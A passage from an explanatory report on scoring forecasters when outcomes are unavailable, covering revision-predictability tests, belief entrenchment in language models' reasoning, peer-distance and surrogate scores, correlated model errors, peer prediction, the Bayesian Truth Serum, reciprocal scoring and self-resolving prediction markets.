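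Several things could explain why people who made small, frequent updates were more accurate in these tournaments. People who check the news every day learn less at each check than people who check once a month, so small updates may be a sign of diligence. Large updates may also be a sign of a poor first forecast that needed a big correction. Update size correlated at 0.66 with how far people's first forecasts were from those of their peers, which fits this second explanation.

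A forecaster who knows about these measures can easily game them. Someone who wants to move from 40% to 60% can do it in twenty daily steps of one point. This makes the updates small and frequent, and cuts the movement from 0.04 to 0.002. It also makes the forecasts worse, because they are out of date for most of the twenty days. Nordhaus's test would detect this, since each revision predicts the next.

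### Testing language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models' revisions are predictable while they reason about a question. They fitted the line

revision = *a* + *M* × starting probability + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a rational forecaster. If the slope is positive, high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, relative to the average revision. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

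The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from a debating forum on Reddit, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some received no special instructions, some were told to question their first opinion, and others were told to defend it.

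The slope was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on opinions. A slope of 0.037 means that at each reasoning step, a model that started at 80% typically moved up about two points more than one that started at 30%. Telling models to question their first opinion made little difference on average. When the models debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

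Augenblick and Rabin found roughly the opposite in people, whose forecasts tended to drift back toward 50%. But the two studies measured different things, because the people were responding to months of news, while the models received no new evidence about the forecasting questions as they reasoned.

The probabilities also came from a separate model, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and gave its own estimate after each step, so the score partly measures how persuasive the reasoning is to a reader. Other models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.75 to 0.78, and two people's ratings of a few problems correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. Random rating errors are unlikely to explain the positive slopes, because if a starting probability is too high by accident, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope down.

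He and colleagues also found that models with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to a score slightly worse than 0.25. All these forecasters therefore scored close to what they would have scored by always answering 50%, so the result is little evidence of whether the measure can rank good forecasters.

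The results may also be out of date, because most leading models are now trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the main comparison trained this way, had significantly less belief entrenchment than the others. He and colleagues suggest testing how models respond to new evidence from searches, but this would require keeping the answers out of the search results, which is also a problem for backtests.

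### Forecasters who never update

A forecaster who gives the same probability every month passes all the tests of predictability, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are both zero and there is no revision to predict. A forecaster who overlooks half the news can also pass if they respond correctly to the rest. The tests show whether forecasters respond properly to the evidence they use, but not whether they have looked for enough of it.

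These tests are also poor at detecting a bad starting point. In simulations with 100 series of forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin's test flagged a forecaster who gave news 15% too little weight 63% of the time. It flagged one who updated correctly but started at 60% instead of 50% only 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. An evaluator should therefore report how much each forecaster's forecasts changed, and check whether those who barely changed theirs missed important news.

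### Noise that looks like revision

Language models have the opposite problem, because they can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has happened. If each answer contains an independent random error with variance *σ*², the errors add 2*σ*² to the expected excess movement at every revision. If a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points around a forecast near 50%, each new run adds 0.005. Fifty weekly runs therefore add 0.25, which is as much movement as a rational forecaster would expect over the whole life of a question that starts at 50%.

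The evaluator can measure this noise by running the model several times on the same day with the same evidence. Averaging ten runs each week would cut the added movement from 0.25 to 0.025. But if users rely on single runs, the noise is a real flaw in the forecasts they receive, and the evaluator should report it separately. Replacing the model with a newer version partway through also causes revisions unrelated to news.

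### Rare and distant events

On questions about rare disasters, a rational forecaster can appear to update too little for years. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 and lowers it by one point a year over five quiet years. Their movement is only 0.0005, while uncertainty falls by 0.0425, from 0.09 to 0.0475. The downward revisions also look predictable in hindsight. They are still rational if there was about a 5% chance of a catastrophe during those years, which would have sent the forecast to 100%. Movement and the drop in uncertainty are equal only on average, when the cases where the catastrophe happens are included, and an evaluator who is still collecting forecasts has seen only quiet years.

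Slow questions also provide little data. A forecaster who revises a forecast five times in a year, by two percentage points each time, accumulates 0.002 of movement on that question, so it would take 1,500 such questions to reach the recommended total of 3.

Many AI forecasts are dates instead of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. The drift of consensus AI timelines therefore doesn't prove irrationality by itself. To apply the movement test to dates, the evaluator also has to ask how uncertain the forecaster is about the date, because for a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in variance.

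## Scoring forecasters by their distance from their peers

Tests of revision rarely catch a forecaster who starts from the wrong probability and then updates it correctly. Comparing the forecast with other people's can reveal the problem on the first day. If someone gives a 90% chance to an event that most informed people put near 20%, that person is probably wrong. A peer-distance score, known in the literature as a proxy score, is based on this comparison. An evaluator builds an estimate from other people's forecasts and scores each forecaster against it as if it were the outcome.

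### Replacing the outcome with an estimate

Under the squared score, a forecaster who reports *p* gets (*p* − *c*)², where *c* is the estimate and lower scores are better. This is the same calculation as scoring against a later price, but the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the price.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this score keeps forecasters honest. Suppose a forecaster expects *c* to average *m*, with variance *v*. Their expected score is

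(*p* − *m*)² + *v*

The forecaster can't control *v*, so their best report is *m*. If they believe the probability is *q* and expect the estimate to average *q* too, they do best to report *q* honestly. This holds even if the estimate is far off on any one question, as long as the forecaster can't predict in which direction.

The condition fails for people who know that their view is unusual. Suppose an engineer has good reason to give a 30% chance to a power-grid failure but expects peers to say 10%. The engineer's expected penalty is 0.04 higher for reporting 30% than for reporting 10%. Someone with private information often knows which way other people will err, although Witkowski and colleagues think forecasters are unlikely to know how the estimate is biased. Forecasters with more private information gain more by hiding it.

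The estimate also has to combine the forecasts sensibly. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private, see heads, and correctly put the chance of heads on the next toss at 68%. Their average is 68%, but two heads together support a forecast of 76%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore used the extremized mean, which pushes the average forecast *a* away from 50%:

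*c* = *a*² / (*a*² + (1 − *a*)²)

An average of 70% becomes about 84%. How far to push the average depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both people had watched the same toss, 68% would have been correct.

### Tests on later accuracy

Witkowski and colleagues tested the score on one season of the Good Judgment Project, using forecasts from the first week of each of 98 questions. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they picked a winner by peer distance on 30 questions and checked whether the same forecaster had the better Brier score on 30 other questions. The two results agreed 65% of the time, compared with 71% when they used outcomes to score both sets.

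Thirty outcomes don't always identify the better forecaster, so 65% understates how well the peer-distance score works. Witkowski and colleagues estimated that 30 outcomes identify the better forecaster 82% of the time, and 30 peer-distance scores do so 73% of the time. With four or fewer questions, peer distance did slightly better than outcomes, probably because a few outcomes are so noisy. Peer distance improved more slowly as they added questions, which suggests that its estimate was somewhat biased.

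Atanasov and Himmelstein calculated peer-distance scores for the 515 project forecasters described earlier. The scores correlated with error at 0.69 on the same questions and 0.60 on other questions. Past accuracy correlated more strongly with error, at 0.74, but peer distance was the best measure they tested that didn't use outcomes. Diligence may explain part of the 0.60 correlation, because forecasters who don't update their forecasts fall behind as the consensus moves. When only first forecasts were counted, the correlation was 0.52.

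In the same data, forecasters who were close to the consensus but gave more extreme probabilities tended to be especially accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that this pattern might disappear if the consensus were more extreme.

In the Good Judgment Project, people chose which questions to answer and when. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, avoided this by having everyone forecast the same events at the same times. According to their presentation *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, they recruited 406 people online before the 2020 US election and asked for forecasts in five rounds, on subjects such as the election, the price of Bitcoin and new COVID-19 cases. Most of the analysis covers the 175 people who completed every round.

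Across 11 questions, peer-distance scores correlated with Brier scores at 0.66. To test whether the scores predicted accuracy on other questions, the researchers split the 11 into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. The average correlation between peer distance on one group and accuracy on the other was 0.44, almost as high as the correlation for past accuracy. Eleven questions from a single autumn are a small sample, even with many forecasters.

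The presentation mostly uses a variant called the expected Brier score, which is the Brier score a forecast would get on average if the consensus were the true probability. If a forecaster says 15% and the consensus is 25%, the score is 0.1975, of which 0.01 comes from the disagreement. The rest is the same for everyone who answers the question at that time, so the variant doesn't change their ranking.

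### Recent psychometric work

A newer study, *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, collected forecasts from 894 people. It found that comparing people's forecasts with those of their peers measured skill more efficiently than comparing them with outcomes. An average of many forecasts, like a later price, can be less noisy than a single outcome, and the study's simulations identify conditions under which this happens.

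*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a different shortcut, a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, explains that people answer each forecasting question with five increasing numbers that describe how likely they think different values of a future quantity are. The reasoning tasks include using base rates and updating on new evidence, and performance on them predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

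The test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. The top 20% of test takers were about as accurate as superforecasters. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so recruiting only people above that level would exclude the other third.

The test is only partly an early measure, because no one can score its forecasting questions against outcomes until they resolve. It was also developed for people, and a leading language model would probably do well on most of the reasoning tasks whether or not it was good at forecasting.

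### Correcting for a noisy stand-in

An evaluator can also replace the outcome with a yes or no drawn from a randomly chosen peer's forecast. If the peer says 70%, the evaluator records a yes with 70% probability. These substitute answers are often wrong, which distorts the score. If they are wrong 20% of the time whatever the true outcome, a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 62%.

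Surrogate scoring rules remove this distortion. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start with two error rates: *e*₁ is the chance that the stand-in is no when the event happens, and *e*₀ is the chance that it is yes when the event doesn't happen. Let *B*₁ be the forecast's Brier score if the event happens and *B*₀ its score if it doesn't. The corrected scores are

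Stand-in is yes: [(1 − *e*₀)*B*₁ − *e*₁*B*₀] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

Stand-in is no: [(1 − *e*₁)*B*₀ − *e*₀*B*₁] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

For a forecast of 70% and error rates of 20%, the score is −0.043 if the stand-in is yes and 0.623 if it is no. If the event happens, the stand-in is yes 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the average is 0.49. Both averages equal the Brier score the forecast would get from the real outcome.

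The correction makes scores noisier. In this example, it widens the gap between the two possible scores from 0.40 to 0.67. With error rates of 40%, the gap would be 2.0, and the evaluator would need many more questions to tell forecasters apart.

The evaluator also has to estimate the error rates without knowing any outcomes. Liu and Chen do this by measuring how often one random peer says yes, how often two both say yes, and how often three all say yes. If *π* is the share of events that happen, these frequencies are

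*π*(1 − *e*₁)ᵏ + (1 − *π*)*e*₀ᵏ, for *k* = 1, 2 and 3

Three equations are enough to find the three unknowns, provided the evaluator knows whether more than half of the events happen. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell from the data whether everyone reported what they believed or the opposite.

The equations assume that peers' errors are independent once the outcome is fixed. If people share misconceptions, they agree more often than independent forecasters would, and the method counts some of this agreement as accuracy. Liu and Chen's results are consistent with this. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the method estimated error rates of 35% and 31% when the true rates were 49% and 45%. For skin lesions, it estimated 13% and 29% when the true rates were 29% and 43%. Its estimates were much closer on questions about US state capitals.

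Surrogate scores suit forecasts that may never be checkable. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes testing them in a project on whether published research findings would replicate.

### Counting agreements

Kurvers and colleagues proposed a simpler measure in 2019. They counted every forecast above 50% as a yes and every forecast below 50% as a no, then calculated how often each person agreed with everyone else. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that this measure's rank correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 across four data sets. Agreement and accuracy were measured on the same questions, so these correlations don't establish how well agreement predicts accuracy on new ones.

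Agreement with other forecasters indicates skill only if those forecasters are usually right. Suppose they are right 80% of the time and errors are independent. Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 74% of questions, and someone who is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. If the others are right only 40% of the time, the agreement rates become 42% and 48%, so the worse forecaster gets the better score.

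The measure also ignores how far a forecast is from 50%, so a 1% chance and a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe both count as a no.

The choice among these scoring rules seems to matter less than the quality of the peers. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, compared peer-distance scores, surrogate scores and three scores based on correlations between people's answers. In each of 14 data sets, they used each score to select about the top 10% of forecasters, with a minimum of ten people. Averaging everyone's forecasts gave a mean Brier score of 0.145. Averaging only the selected people's forecasts improved it to between 0.111 and 0.115, with no significant difference among the five scores. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that earlier experiments on surrogate scores also did little to distinguish the competing methods.

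The gains were less reliable when the crowd was often wrong. In one Good Judgment data set, the majority was right on 92% of questions, and selecting forecasters improved the average forecast's Brier score from 0.087 to 0.040 or lower. In another data set, where 20 people answered 90 questions and the majority was right on only 62%, selecting forecasters by any of the five scores made the average forecast worse.

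### When the only dissenter is right

Suppose ten people forecast a group of similar events that each have a 40% chance of happening. Nine rely on the same mistaken argument. Three of these say 5%, three say 10% and three say 15%. The tenth found the mistake and says 40%. The table shows each person's squared distance from the average of the other nine forecasts, before and after extremizing, and their expected Brier score.

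| Forecast | Distance from average | Distance from extremized average | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0900 | 0.1504 | 0.240 |
| 15% | 0.0005 | 0.0166 | 0.303 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.0059 | 0.330 |
| 5% | 0.0079 | 0.0006 | 0.363 |

The tenth forecaster is the most accurate but ranks last under both versions of the peer-distance score. With the extremized average, the whole ranking is backwards, because extremizing further lowers an estimate that is already too low.

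Suppose a forecaster says 40% when their peers say 10%. They get the same score whether the true chance is 40% or 10%, because they are 30 points from their peers either way. Yet if the true chance is 40%, including them would raise the group's average forecast from 10% to 13% and improve its expected Brier score from 0.330 to 0.313. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a score that rewards people for improving the group's forecast by comparing the crowd's accuracy with and without each person, but it can't be calculated until the outcomes are known.

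Real forecasters share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined models that forecast US COVID-19 cases. Combining them improved accuracy by 34%, whereas combining unbiased models with independent errors would have improved it by 97%. Shared errors are especially concerning for questions about AI decades from now, because forecasters often read the same arguments and have no outcomes to learn from.

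### Better peers, or screening only

One remedy is to build the estimate from people with good records. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest superforecasters as a possible reference group. If three superforecasters outside the group of ten all said 35%, scoring everyone against them would rank the tenth person first and put the others in the correct order.

This works only if the reference group doesn't share the mistake. Superforecasters' records come mostly from short-term questions. If two skilled groups disagree about the long term, the choice between them largely determines who scores well. Evaluators also shouldn't choose the reference group by peer distance, since in the example this would exclude the only person who was right.

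Evaluators could instead use peer distance only to screen out poor forecasters. Himmelstein and colleagues found that it separated poor forecasters from the rest more clearly than it separated good from very good. Forecasts from a single person chosen by peer distance were about as accurate as the average forecast of a much larger random group. The benefit came from avoiding people who make large errors, and the selected forecasters were no more accurate than the full crowd.

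Screening can still remove the wrong person. A rule that dropped the furthest 10% would drop the tenth forecaster in the example. Before excluding someone, an evaluator can check whether their distance from the consensus spans many topics or only one. A careless forecaster is likely to be far from the consensus on many topics, while someone with unusual knowledge may differ only on the topic they know well.

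### When the peers are language models

An evaluator can collect a hundred forecasts from language models in minutes, which makes peer-distance scores easy to compute. But the models' errors are highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

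If the models are equally accurate, a correlation of 0.77 means that averaging three of them reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. Adding more models could raise that number to at most 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit would be five.

The figure of 0.77 may overstate how much the models share mistakes. If errors are measured against yes-or-no outcomes, luck in the outcomes affects every model at once. For example, two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors. But models also share mistakes on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another. These rates were about double the study's estimate for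 chance, or higher. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so a group of better models won't necessarily make more independent errors.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Scoring the models by their agreement with the majority would have penalized the best one whenever it was right and the majority was wrong. Asking models separately doesn't solve the problem, because *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that models making trading decisions agreed even then.

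Surrogate scores don't solve this problem either. If every peer gives the same yes-or-no answers, then any two or three of them all say yes as often as any one of them does. Liu and Chen's equations then give error rates of zero, no matter how many answers are wrong.

A developer can also exploit peer-distance scores by entering the same model many times. Suppose ten people forecast 40% and a developer adds 30 copies of a model that forecasts 10%. The average falls to 17.5%. Even if the evaluator leaves out each forecaster's own answer, each copy gets a distance of about 0.006 and each person gets a much worse 0.053. The evaluator can fix this by counting the copies as one forecaster, which raises the model's distance to 0.09 and lowers each person's to 0.0009.

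Different models that make similar mistakes are harder to deal with. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that characteristics such as developer and accuracy explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how often pairs of models made the same errors. An evaluator who counts each developer's models once will therefore still have peers that share mistakes for unknown reasons.

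## Rewarding honest forecasts when no outcome will arrive

Peer-distance scores, which rate a forecast by how close it is to other forecasts, give forecasters a reason to hide unusual views. Ordinary scoring removes that reason when the question resolves, because it compares each forecast with the outcome. If the question never resolves, an evaluator can compare forecasts only with each other, and rewarding agreement encourages forecasters to report what they expect others to report.

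Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to reward honest reports without a known outcome, by comparing the reports with one another. Even if a rule makes people honest, its scores may not identify accurate forecasters, because honest people can be wrong. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* notes that theorists have focused overwhelmingly on incentives for honesty, and argues that these incentives aren't enough to show that a rule suits a particular use.

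### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) introduced the peer-prediction method, which gave the field its name, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They wrote mainly about product reviews, but also had in mind outcomes that arrive too late to motivate anyone.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product pleases 85% of buyers and a low-quality one pleases 45%. Someone who dislikes the product still thinks there is a 54% chance that another buyer liked it. If a website pays reviewers for agreeing with each other, this person is more likely to be paid for claiming to have liked it.

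Under peer prediction, the website turns each review into a forecast of another buyer's review. If the first buyer reports liking the product, the website gives a 71% chance that the second buyer will too. If the first buyer reports disliking it, the website says 54%. It then scores this forecast against the second buyer's actual review. Miller and colleagues use the logarithmic score in this example, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. A buyer who disliked the product can expect:

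| Report | Website's forecast that the other buyer liked it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked it (honest) | 54% | −0.69 |
| Liked it | 71% | −0.75 |

An honest report earns the highest expected score because it leads the website to make the forecast that the buyer would have made, and because the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule.

Peer prediction works only if one person's experience carries information about another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, describes a failed attempt to design a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading. The scheme scored graders against a quantity unrelated to what they had seen, so it couldn't reward them for reporting what they saw.

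The website also has to know how often products of each quality please buyers. It can estimate this from past reviews, but nobody has comparable past data for a one-off question about AI in 2050. If forecasters disagree with the operator's assumptions, they may distort their reports to bring the operator's forecast closer to their own. Miller and colleagues suggest letting people state their own assumptions before they see the product.

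Reviewers with more precise information can expect higher scores, so the scores partly reflect skill. But they also depend on luck. An honest buyer who liked the product expects a score of −0.60, while one who disliked it expects −0.69, even if both judge products equally well.

### When everyone gives the same answer

In the example, honesty has the best expected score only if the other buyer is also honest. If everyone else claims to like every product, a buyer who does the same scores −0.34, while one who honestly reports disliking the product scores −0.62.

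Game theorists call this an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. It is an uninformative equilibrium because the reports are the same whatever people know. Buyers also do better this way than when they are all honest, which gives them an average of −0.63.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and could see their potential earnings. They quickly coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more than honest ones. Workers with no incentive to be honest told the truth more often. Honesty took no effort in this game, so the experiment didn't test whether payments can motivate people to do research.

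Later designs try to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. If there are many similar questions, the operator can reward only agreement beyond what people's overall answering habits would produce, so someone who says yes to everything gets no reward. But according to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), one well-known design of this kind still has a dishonest equilibrium that is rewarded as much as honesty. These designs are also hard to apply to long-run questions about AI, because few such questions are similar enough to treat as repetitions of one another.

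### The Bayesian Truth Serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed the need for the operator to know how people's reports are related. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score favors answers that are more common than people collectively predicted, which Prelec calls "surprisingly common."

For a large group, the score of someone who gives answer *k* is

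ln(*s*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + Σⱼ *s*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ⱼ is the share of people who give answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is the respondent's prediction of that share, and *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer *k*. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. The sum rewards accurate predictions, and its maximum is 0.

Suppose a survey asks many experts whether they believe AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Before considering their own views, they all think it equally likely that 40% or 10% of experts believe this. Believers treat their own view as evidence that it is common, so they raise the chance of the 40% case to 80% and expect 34% of experts to say yes. Nonbelievers lower the chance of the 40% case to 40% and expect 22% to say yes.

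If everyone is honest, the first term of the score is:

| Actual share of believers | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

In the 40% case, for example, the geometric mean of the predictions is 26.2%, and ln(0.40/0.262) = 0.42.

A believer puts an 80% chance on the top row, so answering yes has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17. Answering no has an expected score of −0.12. Believers therefore do best by saying yes, although they expect 66% of people to say no. A rule that rewarded agreement would have led them to say no. Nonbelievers also do best by answering honestly, with an expected score of 0.02 for no and −0.33 for yes.

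Honest answers tend to be surprisingly common because people who hold a view expect it to be more widespread than others do. The group's prediction of how common the view is includes estimates from people who don't hold it, so a believer expects that prediction to be too low.

In theory, the scores can also show who was better informed. In the 40% case, the two parts of the formula add up to 0.42 for believers and −0.28 for nonbelievers. The difference is ln 2, or about 0.69, because believers had given the 40% case twice the probability that nonbelievers did. In general, when everyone is honest and started with the same beliefs, the gap between two people's scores equals the gap they would have had under the logarithmic score if someone had revealed the true case.

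But the true case here is how many experts hold a view, not whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The scores identify accurate forecasters only if the view's popularity depends on whether it is true. If 40% of experts expect a catastrophe because of a persuasive but mistaken argument, those experts get the best scores.

Experiments support the claim that the rule encourages honesty. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes several studies in which people reported which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items didn't exist. The scores heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the fake items, and paying people by score made them more honest. Researchers can check whether someone is lying about knowing a fake brand, but these studies provide little evidence about whether sincere forecasts are accurate.

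### What the truth serum assumes

The rule assumes a common prior, meaning that people with the same evidence would all give the same probabilities. This is doubtful for AI risk, where people who have read the same arguments still disagree.

It also doesn't give the group as a whole a higher score for honesty. In a large group, the two parts of the formula cancel out, so the average score is zero whatever people report, and they can't all gain by lying together or by thinking hard. Smaller groups of colluders may still gain at others' expense.

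The Bayesian Truth Serum needs many respondents to reward honesty reliably, and the number depends on their beliefs, which the operator doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives a three-person example in which an honest answer has an expected score of −0.45 and a false one 0.30.

Their robust version works with as few as three people. The operator takes a second person's prediction of what percentage of people will say yes. If the first person says yes, the operator raises this prediction by its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, and if the first person says no, the operator lowers it by the same amount. The operator then uses the Brier score to score both the adjusted prediction and the first person's own prediction against a third person's answer.

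Suppose the first person in the catastrophe survey is a believer. If the second person is also a believer and predicts 34%, the first person's answer changes that prediction to 68% if it is yes and 0% if it is no. The chance that the third person says yes is then about 38%, which is closer to 68%, so the first person should answer yes. If the second person is a nonbeliever who predicts 22%, the adjusted predictions are 44% and 0%, and the correct probability is about 32%, so yes is again the better answer. The method works because learning that the first person is a believer is always a reason to raise the second person's prediction, and the adjusted prediction closer to the correct probability gets the better expected Brier score.

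The robust version handles only yes-or-no answers and still assumes a common prior. Witkowski and Parkes also designed a rule without a common prior, but it requires questioning people before and after they see their evidence, which is impossible for opinions they already hold. The robust version doesn't prevent collusion either. If all three people answer yes and predict that everyone will, they all get perfect scores.

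### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring again rewards forecasters for agreement, but with a carefully chosen group. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer that prediction is.

The argument is that people who expect the other group to aim for accuracy should do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it.

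Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger of rewarding agreement with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each can say zero without thinking, find 100 million in a quick search, or reach 500 million through careful modeling. All three answers are equilibria. But if one forecaster always does the careful work and the others know it, 500 million is the only equilibrium. This assumes that careful forecasters all reach the same answer, which is a strong assumption for questions about AI decades from now.

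Forecasters who know something the other group doesn't still have a reason to hide it. Karger and colleagues suggest countering this with large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But whoever finds it also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. This may be easy for a newly published statistic and hard for an unpopular argument about AI.

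Forecasters may also expect the other group to be biased, may make too little effort, or may have a friend on the other team. The paper's remedies include choosing people with good records, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and keeping team membership anonymous. None of these guarantees that honesty is in a forecaster's interest.

### Testing reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people recruited online ten questions about the end of that month, including questions on COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. For each quantity, participants gave a median estimate and four other percentiles.

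The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups and offered five prizes of $100 in each. One group competed to be closest to the actual outcomes, and another to be closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. In the control group, a random draw decided the winners. Outside these groups, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. The table shows errors relative to the control group's average, measured in that group's standard deviations, so more negative numbers are better.

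| Group | People | Error of median estimates | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

These results are for the typical person in each group, which is why the control group's figures aren't zero. On median estimates, reciprocal and ordinary scoring did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.40), and both beat the control group. Across all five percentiles, ordinary scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (*p* = 0.03). People in the two scored groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey, about 44 minutes with reciprocal scoring and 41 with ordinary scoring, compared with 37 in the control group.

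This is good evidence that an incentive to match skilled forecasters can make people more accurate. But the superforecasters in this experiment competed for prizes based on actual outcomes, so they had no reason to predict what anyone else would say. On a question with no outcome, both groups would be paid only for matching each other, and the experiment didn't test whether they would then settle on a careless answer.

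The experiment also compared groups, so it didn't test whether the individuals with the best reciprocal scores were the most accurate. The closest evidence on that comes from peer-distance scores, which are calculated in a similar way but without telling people to predict their peers.

In a second study in August 2020, researchers paid two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters for matching each other. They estimated US deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change them. The teams largely agreed about which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

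Agreement didn't make the forecasts accurate. The combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. There were actually nearly 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The effects of the policies are harder to check. Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings would do relatively little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy.

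Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%. The incentive to misreport therefore affected some forecasters, even in a group selected for accuracy.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argues for using the method on questions about human extinction, and a large tournament used it on such questions later that year.

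### Markets that settle on their own final forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a prediction market that pays people according to its own final forecast instead of the outcome.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for improving on the forecast before theirs, as judged by the final one. If the previous forecast was *q*, the new one is *p* and the final one is *r*, the payment is

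*r* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

Suppose someone moves the forecast from 40% to 50%. They earn 0.061 if the final forecast is 60% and lose 0.020 if it is 40%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a group that never changes the forecast makes no money.

The final forecaster has seen everyone's reports and has some additional information. If a forecaster reports honestly and later forecasters believe the report, that forecaster should expect the final forecast to equal their own on average, for the same reason that rational forecasters can't predict their own revisions. Predicting the final forecast therefore means reporting what they believe.

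However, a forecaster can also influence the final forecast by lying. Forecasters earn more for agreeing on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one, so one may gain by exaggerating to make later forecasters more confident. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this influence fades as more people with independent information join the market, and that honesty is the best strategy once enough of them have joined.

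The number of people needed depends on how much each one knows. Suppose each forecaster has a private clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time. If the final forecaster has 21 clues that a given forecaster hasn't seen, the paper's formula guarantees that this forecaster's report can shift their own expectation of the final forecast by at most one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the same guarantee requires 149 unseen clues.

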